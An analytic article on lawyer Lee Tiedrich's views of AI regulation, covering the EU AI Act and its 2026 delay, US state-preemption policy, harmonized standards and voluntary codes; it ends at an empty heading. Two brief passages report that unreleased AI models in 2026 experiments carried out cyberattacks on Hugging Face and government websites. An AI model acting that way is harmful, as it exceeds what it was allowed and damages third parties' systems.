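# Lee Tiedrich on AI Governance, Risk Management and Regulation

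## Who Lee Tiedrich is and how they approach AI regulation

Lee Tiedrich is an American lawyer and electrical engineer who works on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI), meaning the laws, standards and company practices that shape how people build and use it. She spent most of her career advising companies at a large law firm, moved to a university in 2021, and has since advised the US government, several international bodies and private clients. Her public position is moderate and has changed little. She thinks AI could do great good and great harm, that law has trouble keeping up, and that governments should look to both binding rules and more flexible instruments. How useful this is to a policymaker depends on the details, which she has supplied unevenly, mostly in interviews and short talks.

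### From technology contracts to AI policy

Tiedrich earned a degree in electrical engineering from Duke University in 1988 and a law degree from the University of Pennsylvania in 1991, according to her faculty page, Duke University's *Lee J Tiedrich*. She then spent 28 years at the global law firm Covington & Burling, where she co-led the AI practice. Much of her work there was more specialized. National Law Review's *Lee J Tiedrich*, a profile from the Covington years, lists patent licenses, software agreements and the intellectual property side of mergers. She therefore came to AI policy from negotiating technology contracts, and much of her later policy work also concerns who may use which data and on what terms.

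She explained her move to Duke in *Lee Tiedrich*, a December 2021 interview on Duke Science & Society's site that first ran in the trade publication AI Magazine. She joined a university program on science and society and, in January 2022, the law school. Her work later shifted toward the engineering school, and she also took on a role at Duke AI Health on responsible AI in health care.

Her advisory posts overlapped with her teaching, and most have now ended. She was a senior AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops measurement methods and technical guidance. She was also a consultant to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy democracies. At the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that works with the OECD, she co-chaired groups on intellectual property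 and the environment. As of November 2026, her OECD biography, *Lee Tiedrich*, describes the NIST and consulting posts in the past tense but still lists her in two expert groups. The European Union's AI Office chose her for the working group on its code of practice for AI developers, according to APCO Worldwide's *Lee Tiedrich*. She was also a senior adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI that more than 30 countries support.

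In the fall of 2025 she was teaching at the University of Maryland as the first fellow of its AI institute. Her biographies from late 2026 differ on whether the Maryland and Duke appointments continue. Her main current job is running Tiedrich Global Strategies, an advisory firm she founded, and she also holds advisory positions at APCO, a public affairs company, and Analysis Group, a consultancy.

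### The benefits-and-risks problem

Since leaving Covington, Tiedrich has repeatedly asked how a society can gain the benefits of AI and limit its harms when the technology moves faster than the law. In the 2021 interview, she described her new law seminar, where students would try to design a legal framework that captured the economic and social benefits while reducing the risks. In a 2024 talk at the World Policy Conference, she called the same task a "grand challenge" and described policymakers around the world rushing to catch up. She added that she tells people she can't predict what the law will look like in a year, only that it will change.

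The phrase appears again in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Across Borders*, a February 11, 2026 interview in The Regulatory Review that gives the fullest statement of her views. By then the list of things to balance had grown. Governments that want the benefits of AI need chips, data centers, energy and data. They must also address privacy, copyright, lost jobs, concentrated market power and the fear of depending on foreign suppliers. She said time was short because AI had developed far faster than the law.

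The biggest change between 2021 and 2026 was in the kind of AI at issue. In a feature in AI Magazine (2022), Tiedrich said that "general AI" was not yet on the market and asked for "good incremental steps" in regulation. The term is loose, and she may have meant AI with human-level abilities in every area. Four years later, the interview was mainly about systems that can do many kinds of tasks.

The framing is limited because almost nobody would reject it. A government that bans some uses of AI and one that clears away rules to speed up data center construction can both say that they are unlocking benefits and managing risks. Tiedrich more or less grants this; she told The Regulatory Review that policymakers are trying to meet the challenge in ways that reflect their own priorities and norms. The hard cases are those where gaining a benefit conflicts with preventing a harm, for example when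 months of extra testing would make a medical tool safer but also keep it from patients who need it now. The "grand challenge" framing provides no way to weigh the two, so her more specific proposals need to provide one.

### Hard law, soft law and rules that follow risk

Tiedrich's proposals rest on a distinction in legal theory between hard law and soft law. Hard law consists of binding rules, such as statutes and regulations, that a state can enforce. Soft law consists of standards, guidelines, codes and tools that guide conduct but aren't binding in themselves. A company that breaks hard law faces a fine or court action, while one that ignores soft law may lose customers or reputation, or may face no consequences.

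Her argument for using both, as she gave it in February 2026, goes roughly like this:

1. The benefits and risks of AI usually differ from one use to another.
2. The technology changes quickly, and a regulatory approach should anticipate that.
3. Soft law can typically adapt to new developments faster than hard law can.
4. So policymakers should consider the role of both.

The idea that risk depends on use is the oldest and most plainly recommended part of Tiedrich's position. In April 2022, in AI Magazine's *Lee Tiedrich on the importance of regulations for AI policy*, she urged governments to keep to a "risk-based and proportionate" approach, in which the strictness of the rules depends on how much harm a use of AI could do. For example, she said a chatbot that recommends movies should not face the same rules as an AI-enabled medical device that helps treat patients. A bad movie recommendation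 does little harm, but a mistake by the device could kill someone. Strict rules for both would burden the chatbot's developer without improving safety, while lenient rules for both would leave patients at risk. When The Regulatory Review asked her about the strengths of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main AI statute, she named its tiers of risk first.

The products in that example are easy to sort because each does one job. General-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of task, is harder to sort. Tiedrich takes her definition of it from the International AI Safety Report. Her examples are the chatbots ChatGPT and Gemini, the image generator Stable Diffusion, the video generator Sora and AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins. She contrasts these with narrow AI, which is built for a specific domain or function, such as fraud detectors, spam filters,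 résumé screeners and grammar checkers like Grammarly. AlphaFold is an awkward fit. She includes it as a sector-specific application that performs many functions, but it works within a single scientific domain, which is close to how she defines narrow AI. A law that imposed duties on general-purpose AI would need to distinguish the two categories more clearly.

Narrow systems can also cause serious harm. A résumé screener does a single task but can shut thousands of qualified people out of work. Under the approach Tiedrich recommended in 2022, regulators would decide how strict to be by how much harm a use of a system could do, not by how general the system is. But they often can't know in advance how a general-purpose system will be used, since the same chatbot may suggest a movie to one person and a drug dose to another. Tiedrich acknowledges that general-purpose AI "presents added challenges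 given its many applications." As she describes it, the EU has responded by placing duties on all general-purpose systems and further duties on those that pose systemic risk. This partly abandons sorting systems by use.

Events in 2026 exposed a different gap, which is that rules based on what customers will use a system for do little to address harm that occurs before its release. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point to badly designed experiments at AI companies over the summer, which led to cyberattacks on the AI company Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models involved were unreleased and still in development and testing. In her 2024 talk, Tiedrich advised companies to have engineers work with legal, ethics and policy staff from the design phase onward, but this falls well short of the legal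 oversight of development that MacCarthy and Beier want.

She is right to say only that soft law is "typically" faster than hard law. A standards body or an agency can revise a guideline without waiting for a legislature to vote, but one of her own examples shows the reverse. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and in February 2026 she listed among its weaknesses that the technical standards it relies on were still unfinished, so the soft law was delaying the hard law. Speed also matters little if a flexible instrument requires little. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the voluntary accord between President Trump and AI companies lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight.

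None of this refutes the conclusion that policymakers should consider both kinds of law, because that conclusion is so mild. It doesn't settle which problems need a statute and which can wait for a standard. In the 2022 interview, Tiedrich was somewhat more definite about standards. She said they give developers clearer guidelines, help customers tell trustworthy products from untrustworthy ones, and make it easier for a new company to compete by showing that it meets a recognized benchmark. She proposed them "in addition to laws and regulations."

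### Why lawyers and engineers should write the rules together

Tiedrich's most strongly held view is that AI regulation requires several disciplines. In the 2024 talk she said, as an engineer who had practiced law, "I feel very strongly that it has to be multidisciplinary." She reasons that a rule achieves its purpose only if many different organizations can carry it out, which depends partly on engineering. Because lawyers and engineers also approach problems differently and use different vocabularies, she thinks they need deliberate effort to reach a common understanding.

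Suppose, for example, that a statute requires hiring software to treat applicants fairly. A lawyer may find that clear enough, but an engineer has to turn it into a test, and there are several to choose from. One test might require the software to select men and women at equal rates, while another might require it to make mistakes about them equally often. When the two groups differ in the qualifications the software measures, it generally can't pass both tests. If no engineer helped draft the statute, it probably won't specify which test applies, and each company will choose its own. Tiedrich's usual remedy is a technical standard, an agreed specification for building, testing or managing a system, which can help people interpret the law or put it into practice.

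She extends this idea in *UMD INFO College’s Lee Tiedrich Leads Global Efforts to Shape AI Policy*, a 2026 University of Maryland profile, where she says a law may not help much "when nobody knows what to do to implement it." In her view, testing methods, evaluation systems and shared standards have to exist first, and each government can then decide whether to make the rules voluntary or mandatory. She compares AI with prescription drugs, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates in the US. Patients trust these drugs without understanding the science because they go through a system of testing, review and oversight. She argues that AI doesn't have such a system yet.

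Tiedrich's FDA comparison also supports the case for binding law. The agency can keep a drug off the market because Congress gave it that power, and drug companies pay for expensive trials largely because they can't sell their drugs without them. Tiedrich may well be right that a law works badly without the infrastructure to carry it out, but a binding law is also one of the main reasons anyone builds that infrastructure. Waiting for the tests before writing the statute could therefore delay both for a long time.

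Writing rules with engineers also raises a worry about who employs them. Lewis, another interviewee in the 2022 feature, observed that industry does far more research than the government and that governments now depend on what industry develops. If companies supply most of the expertise, they may also end up making the value judgments in a specification, such as which test of fairness to use. Tiedrich's answer in AI Magazine was to propose round tables, convened by universities, that would include civil society and academics as well as companies. These would help policymakers hear the objections, but they wouldn't give a small advocacy group the staff to attend years of standards meetings.

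### What the public record can support

Much of the evidence for Tiedrich's views comes from interviews, in which the interviewer chooses the topics and her answers are short. Many of those answers describe the current situation without judging it. When The Regulatory Review asked her to compare American and European policy, she described the Trump administration's "minimally burdensome" approach largely in its own terms and gave no opinion. On whether policymakers should clarify how copyright applies to AI training data, she said that views differ. When she says that businesses find the EU AI Act too burdensome, she is reporting their view. Her recommendations to policymakers are firmer evidence of what she thinks, and there are more of them from 2022 than from 2026.

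In large type, the 2022 feature attributes to Tiedrich the statement that regulation is not an "either/or" choice between innovation and other values. A few pages later, AI Magazine credits the same words to Lewis. The idea fits what Tiedrich says elsewhere, but the statement isn't safe to quote as hers.

Her institutional work is even weaker evidence of her own views. She told the 2024 conference that she wears many hats and was giving her personal views, not those of the US government or any other institution. Conversely, two documents that carry her name along with others can't show what she would have written alone. APCO calls her the lead author of an OECD paper on AI and scraped data, but more than 40 countries approved it, so it is bound to contain compromises. She was also one of 24 senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report, which more than 100 experts worked on.

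She has also worked for groups with a stake in the rules. Analysis Group's *Lee Tiedrich* describes her as helping companies, boards and investors "capture value from AI" while managing legal risk. CIOLook's *Lee Tiedrich*, a promotional profile from about 2024, lists an earlier firm of hers, Tiedrich Tech Strategies, alongside her Duke posts. She also served on a policy committee for the Biden campaign. Nothing suggests that a client or political party dictated her public statements. But an adviser who hopes to work with all kinds of companies and governments has reason to avoid blunt judgments, which may partly explain why her statements are mild.

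BSIA's *Lee Tiedrich*, a biography from a Canadian school of international affairs, listed her as co-author of a casebook, *The Law of Artificial Intelligence*, due from the legal publisher West Academic in 2024. The book probably never appeared. A later biography, World Policy Conference's *Lee Tiedrich*, repeats much of the same wording but omits the casebook, as do her 2026 biographies at APCO and Analysis Group. These omissions don't prove that the project was abandoned, but the casebook can't be used as evidence of her views. *Artificial Intelligence Law* by Kaminski, Ohm and Selbst (2026), forthcoming from an imprint in the West Academic family, is a different casebook with a similar name. Tiedrich did write a chapter on US AI regulation for a Springer Nature volume, *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. According to the University of Maryland profile, the chapter's central idea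 is that law alone can't do everything that many people want from it.

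## Binding rules: the EU AI Act, US policy and the question of a new regulator

Tiedrich, who argues for risk-based rules, has commented on AI regulation in both the EU and the United States. The EU AI Act makes a risk-based approach binding law. The United States has no general AI law, and since 2025 the White House has tried to limit the AI laws that states pass instead.

### Four tiers for systems and separate duties for models

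The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. Its top category is practices it bans outright. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of the internet to build facial recognition databases.

Most of the Act's duties apply to the next tier, high-risk systems. A system can fall in this tier because it is a product already covered by EU safety law, or a safety component of one. The AI-enabled medical device in Tiedrich's 2022 example would normally qualify this way. A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in areas such as education, employment, credit, policing and border control.

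The next tier down carries transparency duties. The developer of a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, and the developer of an image or text generator must mark its output as artificial. The Act does not regulate other systems, including most spam filters. Tiedrich's other example, the chatbot that recommends movies, would need little more than a notice that it is a chatbot.

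The EU's legislators added a chapter on general-purpose models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, explains that the law regulates AI systems according to their risks but general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Developers of these models must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and poses no systemic risk. If a model poses systemic risk, its developer must also test it for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, which is a proxy for the model's capability and doesn't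 measure how customers will use it.

### A résumé screener under the Act

The first step in applying the EU AI Act to a program is to check whether the Act bans it. A program that reads job applications, scores each candidate and shows a recruiter the top five is not banned, although a version that also read applicants' emotions from video interviews might be.

The second step is to check whether the system is listed in Annex III. The Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Annex III*, includes systems intended "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates," which clearly covers the screener. But the Act exempts some listed systems that don't materially influence a decision, such as those that perform a narrow procedural task.

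The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these tests, and its page of worked examples, *Employment*, applies them to hiring. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because its scores are a primary input to their decision. A tool that only organizes the information in résumés into a searchable database is exempt. Adding a "best match" button to such a database could therefore make it high-risk.

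For the ranking tool, the developer must then do roughly the following before selling it:

1. Identify the risks to applicants and reduce them, and keep doing so while the product is in use.
2. Check that the data used for training and testing is relevant and look for bias in it.
3. Write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and give employers instructions for use.
4. Design the tool so that a person can supervise it, and test its accuracy and security.
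5. Run a quality management system, assess the product against the Act's requirements, and register it in an EU database.

Developers of hiring software carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside inspector, so the tier is less like drug approval than the phrase "pre-market regulation" might suggest.

Employers must follow the tool's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, monitor how it works and tell applicants that they are using it. Some employers, mainly public bodies, must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using the tool. An American company may have to comply if it screens candidates based in the EU, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

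If the developer built the screener on another company's general-purpose model, that company has the model duties and the developer has the high-risk duties. The two companies must agree in writing on what information and technical access the developer needs. Otherwise a small software firm would have to vouch for a model it can't inspect.

### What Tiedrich praised, and what the EU changed

In her February 2026 interview with The Regulatory Review, Tiedrich said the strengths of this design include the limited set of bans, the duties before and after a high-risk system reaches the market, and the notices for chatbots. She raised two weaknesses, the unfinished standards and the burden that others, including small and medium-sized businesses, have complained about. She didn't say which duties she would cut.

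The EU was then considering a proposal to delay and simplify the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI. More than 110 European businesses were among those that had lobbied for a two-year pause on the high-risk rules, according to the IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. They got part of what they wanted. The Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to start. It moved the date by 16 months for the uses in Annex III and by a year for products. The main dates, from the official text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) and from the European Parliament's timeline, are now these:

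| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2, 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| Transparency duties | August 2, 2026; generators already on the market had until December 2, 2026 to mark their output |
| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring | December 2, 2027 |
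| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

A screener on the market before December 2, 2027 is exempt from the high-risk duties unless its developer makes significant changes to the design after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A private employer could therefore keep using an old screener indefinitely, while a new and perhaps fairer competing product would have to meet every requirement. Frequent updates will probably bring many old products under these duties, but there is a lot of room to dispute which changes are "significant."

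The Omnibus also makes narrower changes. It lets companies with fewer than 750 employees that fall within a financial limit use simpler documentation, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. It also gives the EU's AI Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a résumé screener built on its own model, the AI Office would supervise it, while a national authority would normally supervise a startup's screener built on the same model.

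The official reasons for the delay support Tiedrich on standards but only partly support the complaint about burden. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legislators say the burden was heavier than expected because standards and national governments' preparations were late. On that account, the problem was mostly timing. Businesses that object to the duties themselves gain only a postponement, and the law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) that the extension doesn't materially reduce the work. The delay hurts job applicants, who must rely on older discrimination and data protection law until at least the end of 2027.

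### American policy and the fight over state laws

US policy has rested largely on executive action, meaning orders, plans and memoranda that the president or agencies issue without a new statute. In October 2023, President Biden ordered agencies to develop AI guidance and required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Tiedrich's 2026 account of American policy doesn't mention it. The order's short life shows a weakness of relying on executive action, because a new president can undo in a day policies that a statute would have protected.

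Tiedrich began with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. She described its three pillars as faster innovation, more infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan calls for removing federal rules that the administration considers unnecessary and for speeding up permits for data centers and energy production. She also pointed to parts of the plan that are not deregulatory, such as developing methods for evaluating AI and preventing malicious actors from misusing it.

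The administration also wants to limit state regulation. Trump signed an executive order on this in December 2025, arguing that a patchwork of rules would hurt growth, as Kim (2026) reported in *The White House has a plan for AI regulation*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs either the courts or Congress. Tiedrich mentioned the court challenges in her interview. The administration made its request to Congress after the interview, in the March 2026 National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence.

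The Framework recommends that Congress preempt state laws, meaning override them with a federal law. The law firm Cooley describes the terms in *White House Releases AI Regulatory Blueprint* (2026). States would keep their general consumer protection, child protection and anti-fraud laws, their zoning powers and control over their own purchases of AI. They could not regulate AI development, place undue burdens on a lawful activity because it involves AI, or penalize developers when other people use their models unlawfully.

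The Framework is only a recommendation, and in late 2026 states were still putting their own laws into effect. The November elections gave Democrats both chambers of the next Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk (2026) summarizes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. That probably makes preemption on Trump's terms less likely, though a bargain that pairs preemption with federal safety rules is still possible.

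Tiedrich noted that the United States has no broad federal statute on privacy or AI, although it criminalizes child sexual abuse material and has the Take It Down Act, a narrower law on non-consensual intimate images. When no such law applies, people can turn to state law or to general federal law, such as the rules against discrimination. She said that differences between state laws make it harder for people to enforce their rights across state lines and more expensive for companies to comply. She said these compliance costs motivate the administration's efforts against state laws, but she did not endorse those efforts.

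An American applicant who suspects that a résumé screener is biased can sue under discrimination law but will rarely know how the software scored the application. Some local governments have tried to address this earlier. New York City, for example, requires audits of automated hiring tools, as the law professor Margot Kaminski (2023) notes in *The Developing Law of AI*. If Congress adopted the Framework, applicants could still sue, because discrimination law applies to everyone, but opponents of the audit rule could argue that it burdens hiring merely because a computer is involved.

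Tiedrich's point about compliance costs is stronger for rules like that one, which can apply to thousands of employers, than for the new state laws on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most advanced models. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires frameworks from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028.

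A developer can handle much of the difference between these laws by meeting the strictest version everywhere. Reporting an incident within 72 hours also satisfies a 15-day deadline, and one audited framework may serve several states. A company of that size can afford the lawyers it would still need to deal with different definitions of an incident. Although a single federal law would be simpler, the Framework would stop states from regulating AI development but create no equivalent federal regime, which would widen the gap in federal law that Tiedrich identified.

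### The 2023 debate over a new regulator

On June 6, 2023, Tiedrich joined an online panel on whether the US needed a new agency to set safety rules for AI and license the developers of large models. The ITIF's *Does the US Need a New AI Regulator?* (2023) lists the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and the policy analysts Adam Thierer and Shane Tews as the other panelists. Tiedrich said there was "a lot of expertise with the current agencies" and wished the government would make the best use of them before creating a new one.

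Broadband Breakfast's *Academics Call for Dedicated Agency for AI Regulation* (2023) reports her remark under a headline that nearly reverses her position. The article also reports that participants agreed a dedicated agency could make AI safer through strict rules before deployment. Tiedrich may have agreed, since she was arguing about what to do first and didn't rule out a new agency later.

Shneiderman's quoted remarks don't call for a new agency either. He thought that regulation could trigger innovation and that the work would take 50 years and need "lots of players." He wanted government agencies to take the lead, with accounting firms and insurers helping to audit AI systems. Having to insure an AI product gives a company a financial reason to make it safer, provided that someone can hold the company liable when the product fails.

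Thierer firmly opposed a new AI agency. The day before, he and Neil Chilson had argued in the R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* that a new agency should supply expertise the government lacks. They conceded that AI has a common technical core, but said that judging its use in transportation or policing takes knowledge that existing agencies already have. They argued that an agency with power over every use of AI would in effect regulate the whole economy. They also feared that the leading AI companies would shape its rules to raise costs for smaller rivals. They proposed examining each use, checking whether markets, private codes and existing agencies already dealt with the risk, and strengthening those agencies where they didn't.

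Tiedrich and Thierer agree on the first step but seem to differ on how much law should follow. Thierer sees private codes as a possible substitute for regulation, while Tiedrich has proposed standards in addition to laws. The White House has since moved closer to Thierer's position. In its Framework, it tells Congress not to create a new rulemaking body for AI and relies on existing agencies and industry-led standards. Cooley warns that without a central coordinator, federal rulemaking could be fragmented, a problem that removing state laws wouldn't solve.

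The argument about expertise works well for the résumé screener, since the government already has people who understand employment discrimination, but it works badly for the development of general-purpose models. When an unreleased model breaks into another company's systems during an experiment, as happened in the summer of 2026, the relevant expertise is the technical core that Thierer and Chilson set aside. The EU has a central body for this, and Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterward. Tiedrich's advice to start with existing agencies was sensible for most uses of AI in 2023, but to apply it to this problem now, she would at least need to say which agency she has in mind. When she later compared AI with prescription drugs, she was discussing testing and review, and she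 left open who should run them.

### Kaminski's objection to risk regulation

Even a well-staffed regulator could define the problem too narrowly. Writing about the draft AI Act and similar proposals, Kaminski argues that risk regulation carries assumptions from fields such as environmental law. Regulators who use it usually try to measure and reduce risks, then accept what remains in return for some social benefit. A government that chooses this method has therefore largely decided that people will use the technology and that the remaining task is to fix it. Kaminski also thinks the method suits some harms poorly. A regulator can count the errors screening software makes, but it is much harder to quantify the loss of dignity or autonomy when software judges a person.

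Even if the screener made fewer mistakes than human recruiters and treated men and women equally by every available test, an applicant might object to having a machine rank people for jobs at all. The Act provides little basis for that objection, because the EU has already decided to allow such tools if developers manage the risks. The final law also contains no individual right of redress, even though its stated purposes include protecting fundamental rights. Kaminski and Selbst, in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, trace this omission to the Act's origins in product safety law. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority and may be able to demand an explanation, but would have to seek compensation under some other law.

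Parts of Tiedrich's position answer this objection. She counts the Act's bans among its strengths, so she doesn't assume that every use of AI should be allowed. She also notes that Americans harmed by AI can seek redress under laws that aren't specific to AI. Kaminski's objection is also limited. Kaminski accepts that AI often harms whole groups in ways that individual lawsuits handle badly, and she wants risk regulation to include more precaution and liability. Tiedrich could agree to all of that and still keep her tiers.

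Tiedrich hasn't said when a use of AI should be banned rather than managed, or whether the law should make it easier for injured people to sue. Her preference for technical standards may also worsen a problem that Kaminski and Selbst see in the EU AI Act. They call the Act a "legal exoskeleton," a hard legal shell around softer technical standards, and think this structure threatens its substance and legitimacy. Private standards bodies will decide much of what the Act's duties for high-risk systems mean in practice. Tiedrich's principle that rules should be stricter where the possible harm is greater gives those bodies little help in weighing an insult to someone's dignity against a cheaper hiring process.

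## Standards, voluntary codes and agreement between countries

Soft law usually takes effect in stages. Governments or experts agree on a principle, for example that AI should be safe. Drafters turn the principle into a standard or code with steps that a company can follow, and some companies adopt it. Then a legislature, regulator or customer starts to rely on it, and companies that ignore it may face legal or commercial consequences. A statute can treat compliance with a standard as evidence that a product is legal, a hospital can write the standard into a purchasing contract, and a court can consult a code when deciding whether a company took reasonable care.

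Many principles and codes never get that far, so the strength of Tiedrich's case for soft law depends on how likely a given document is to do so.

### How a European standard gains legal effect

The EU AI Act has the most formal version of this process. The law states its duties for high-risk systems broadly. The developer of a résumé screener, for instance, must look for bias in its data, but the Act doesn't specify how to measure bias or how much is too much. The European Commission has asked two private standards organizations, CEN and CENELEC, to supply that detail. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* and CEN and CENELEC's own account of their procedures, it works roughly like this:

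1. The Commission sends a request that lists the legal requirements the standards should cover.
2. A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. Experts join it through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend but don't draft.
3. National members and other interested groups comment on each draft, and the members normally hold a final vote.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
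5. Products that meet the listed standard gain a "presumption of conformity," which means that authorities must assume they satisfy the matching duties unless they can show otherwise.

A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way. It would then have to defend its own reading of the law, so most companies will probably follow the standard.

The standards are very late. The Commission requested them in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The European Parliament's timeline shows that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. By late October 2026 only one harmonized standard had appeared, EN 18286 on quality management. The Commission announced its listing in the Official Journal on October 19, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión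 Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. The screener's developer can therefore rely on a standard for its internal quality checks but not for examining its data for bias, which matters more to job applicants.

Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes JTC 21 as unusually large, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries who have argued over working methods and over who may take part. In a separate article, Smith writes that the standards bodies have limited resources and that the EU wants standards in areas with no established practice. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, couldn't meet the need for a quality management standard because its goals and definitions don't match the Act's. Delays also occur in other fields, and Smith points out that the revision of one European cement standard has gone on for more than a decade.

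In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up their work on standards. They announced in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts. They would also skip the final vote on a draft if the public comment stage went well, and deal with any comments in the next version. Most of the standards were still in development in late October, so the target of the last quarter of 2026 looked doubtful.

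Because of the shortcut, a civil society group that finds a flaw in a draft test for bias may have to wait for the second edition, by which time companies will have built products around the first. This makes Kaminski and Selbst's worry about the legitimacy of privately written standards more pressing. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, seems to share some of that worry. In November 2026 she pressed the Commission for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

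### The OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the EU code

The OECD AI Principles are further from enforcement. OECD governments adopted them in 2019 and revised them in 2024. By then, 47 governments and other bodies, including the EU, had endorsed them. Under five of the principles, people should build and use AI for the general benefit, with respect for human rights and fairness, transparently, safely and accountably. Another five recommend policies to governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers. Companies don't sign the principles. Their clearest legal effect so far is that the EU modeled the AI Act's definition of an "AI system" on the OECD's. Companies therefore have to interpret wording that began as soft law to determine whether the Act covers their products.

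The G7, a group of seven large democracies, issued the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. The code's 11 actions include testing systems before release, watching for misuse afterward, securing models against theft and protecting personal data and intellectual property. When Tiedrich spoke at the World Policy Conference in December 2024, the G7 was still working with the OECD on a way to monitor the code. The result, launched in February 2025, is a public questionnaire on how companies carry out the actions. About 20 organizations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Customers and governments can compare the answers, but the OECD doesn't audit them.

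The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is more closely tied to law. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission, with comments from roughly a thousand participants. These included a working group to which the AI Office had named Tiedrich. The experts published the code in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers whose models pose systemic risk. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by the start of August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

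Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties it helps companies meet are mandatory. The Commission's AI Office can now enforce those duties, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The code gives signatories less protection than a harmonized standard would, because it carries no presumption of conformity. As of October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the code will probably serve in their place for years.

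Lawyers have already begun to treat the EU GPAI Code of Practice like legislation. Under one of its commitments, a developer must decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who checks that the system is functioning. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets that commitment as lawyers would a statute, by its ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and its purpose.

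### How much harmonization is enough

In the 2024 talk, Tiedrich said that countries will have different laws, "which is their prerogative," and that these should fit their cultures and societies. She also wanted "some level of harmonization." In February 2026, she called in The Regulatory Review for enough "regulatory interoperability" to let responsible AI products cross borders. The term means that countries' rules are compatible enough for one product to comply with all of them.

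Interoperability is a more modest goal than a common law. Suppose a company sells its résumé screener in France and Japan. The two countries' rules would be interoperable if the company could test the software once and use the same results in both, even if France allowed a smaller gap between men's and women's error rates than Japan did. The countries would need to agree on what counts as an error and how to measure it, but not on how much unfairness to tolerate. Tiedrich probably has this in mind, since she thinks shared testing methods should come first.

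The Hiroshima questionnaire slightly reduces duplicate reporting, because a developer can describe its practices once, in terms that several governments recognize. But no government has to accept the answers in place of its own paperwork, and revising the questions can't change that. It would help more if regulators agreed that a Hiroshima report satisfies part of a legal duty.

ISO/IEC 42001 shows how hard that can be. The EU prefers to build on international standards and has arrangements for adopting them whole, but it commissioned its own quality management standard after finding that ISO/IEC 42001 served a different purpose. A company that had already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 now has a second standard to consider. Tiedrich hasn't said how much duplication of this kind she would accept, or which differences between countries she would try to remove first.

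### Codes and contracts for scraped data

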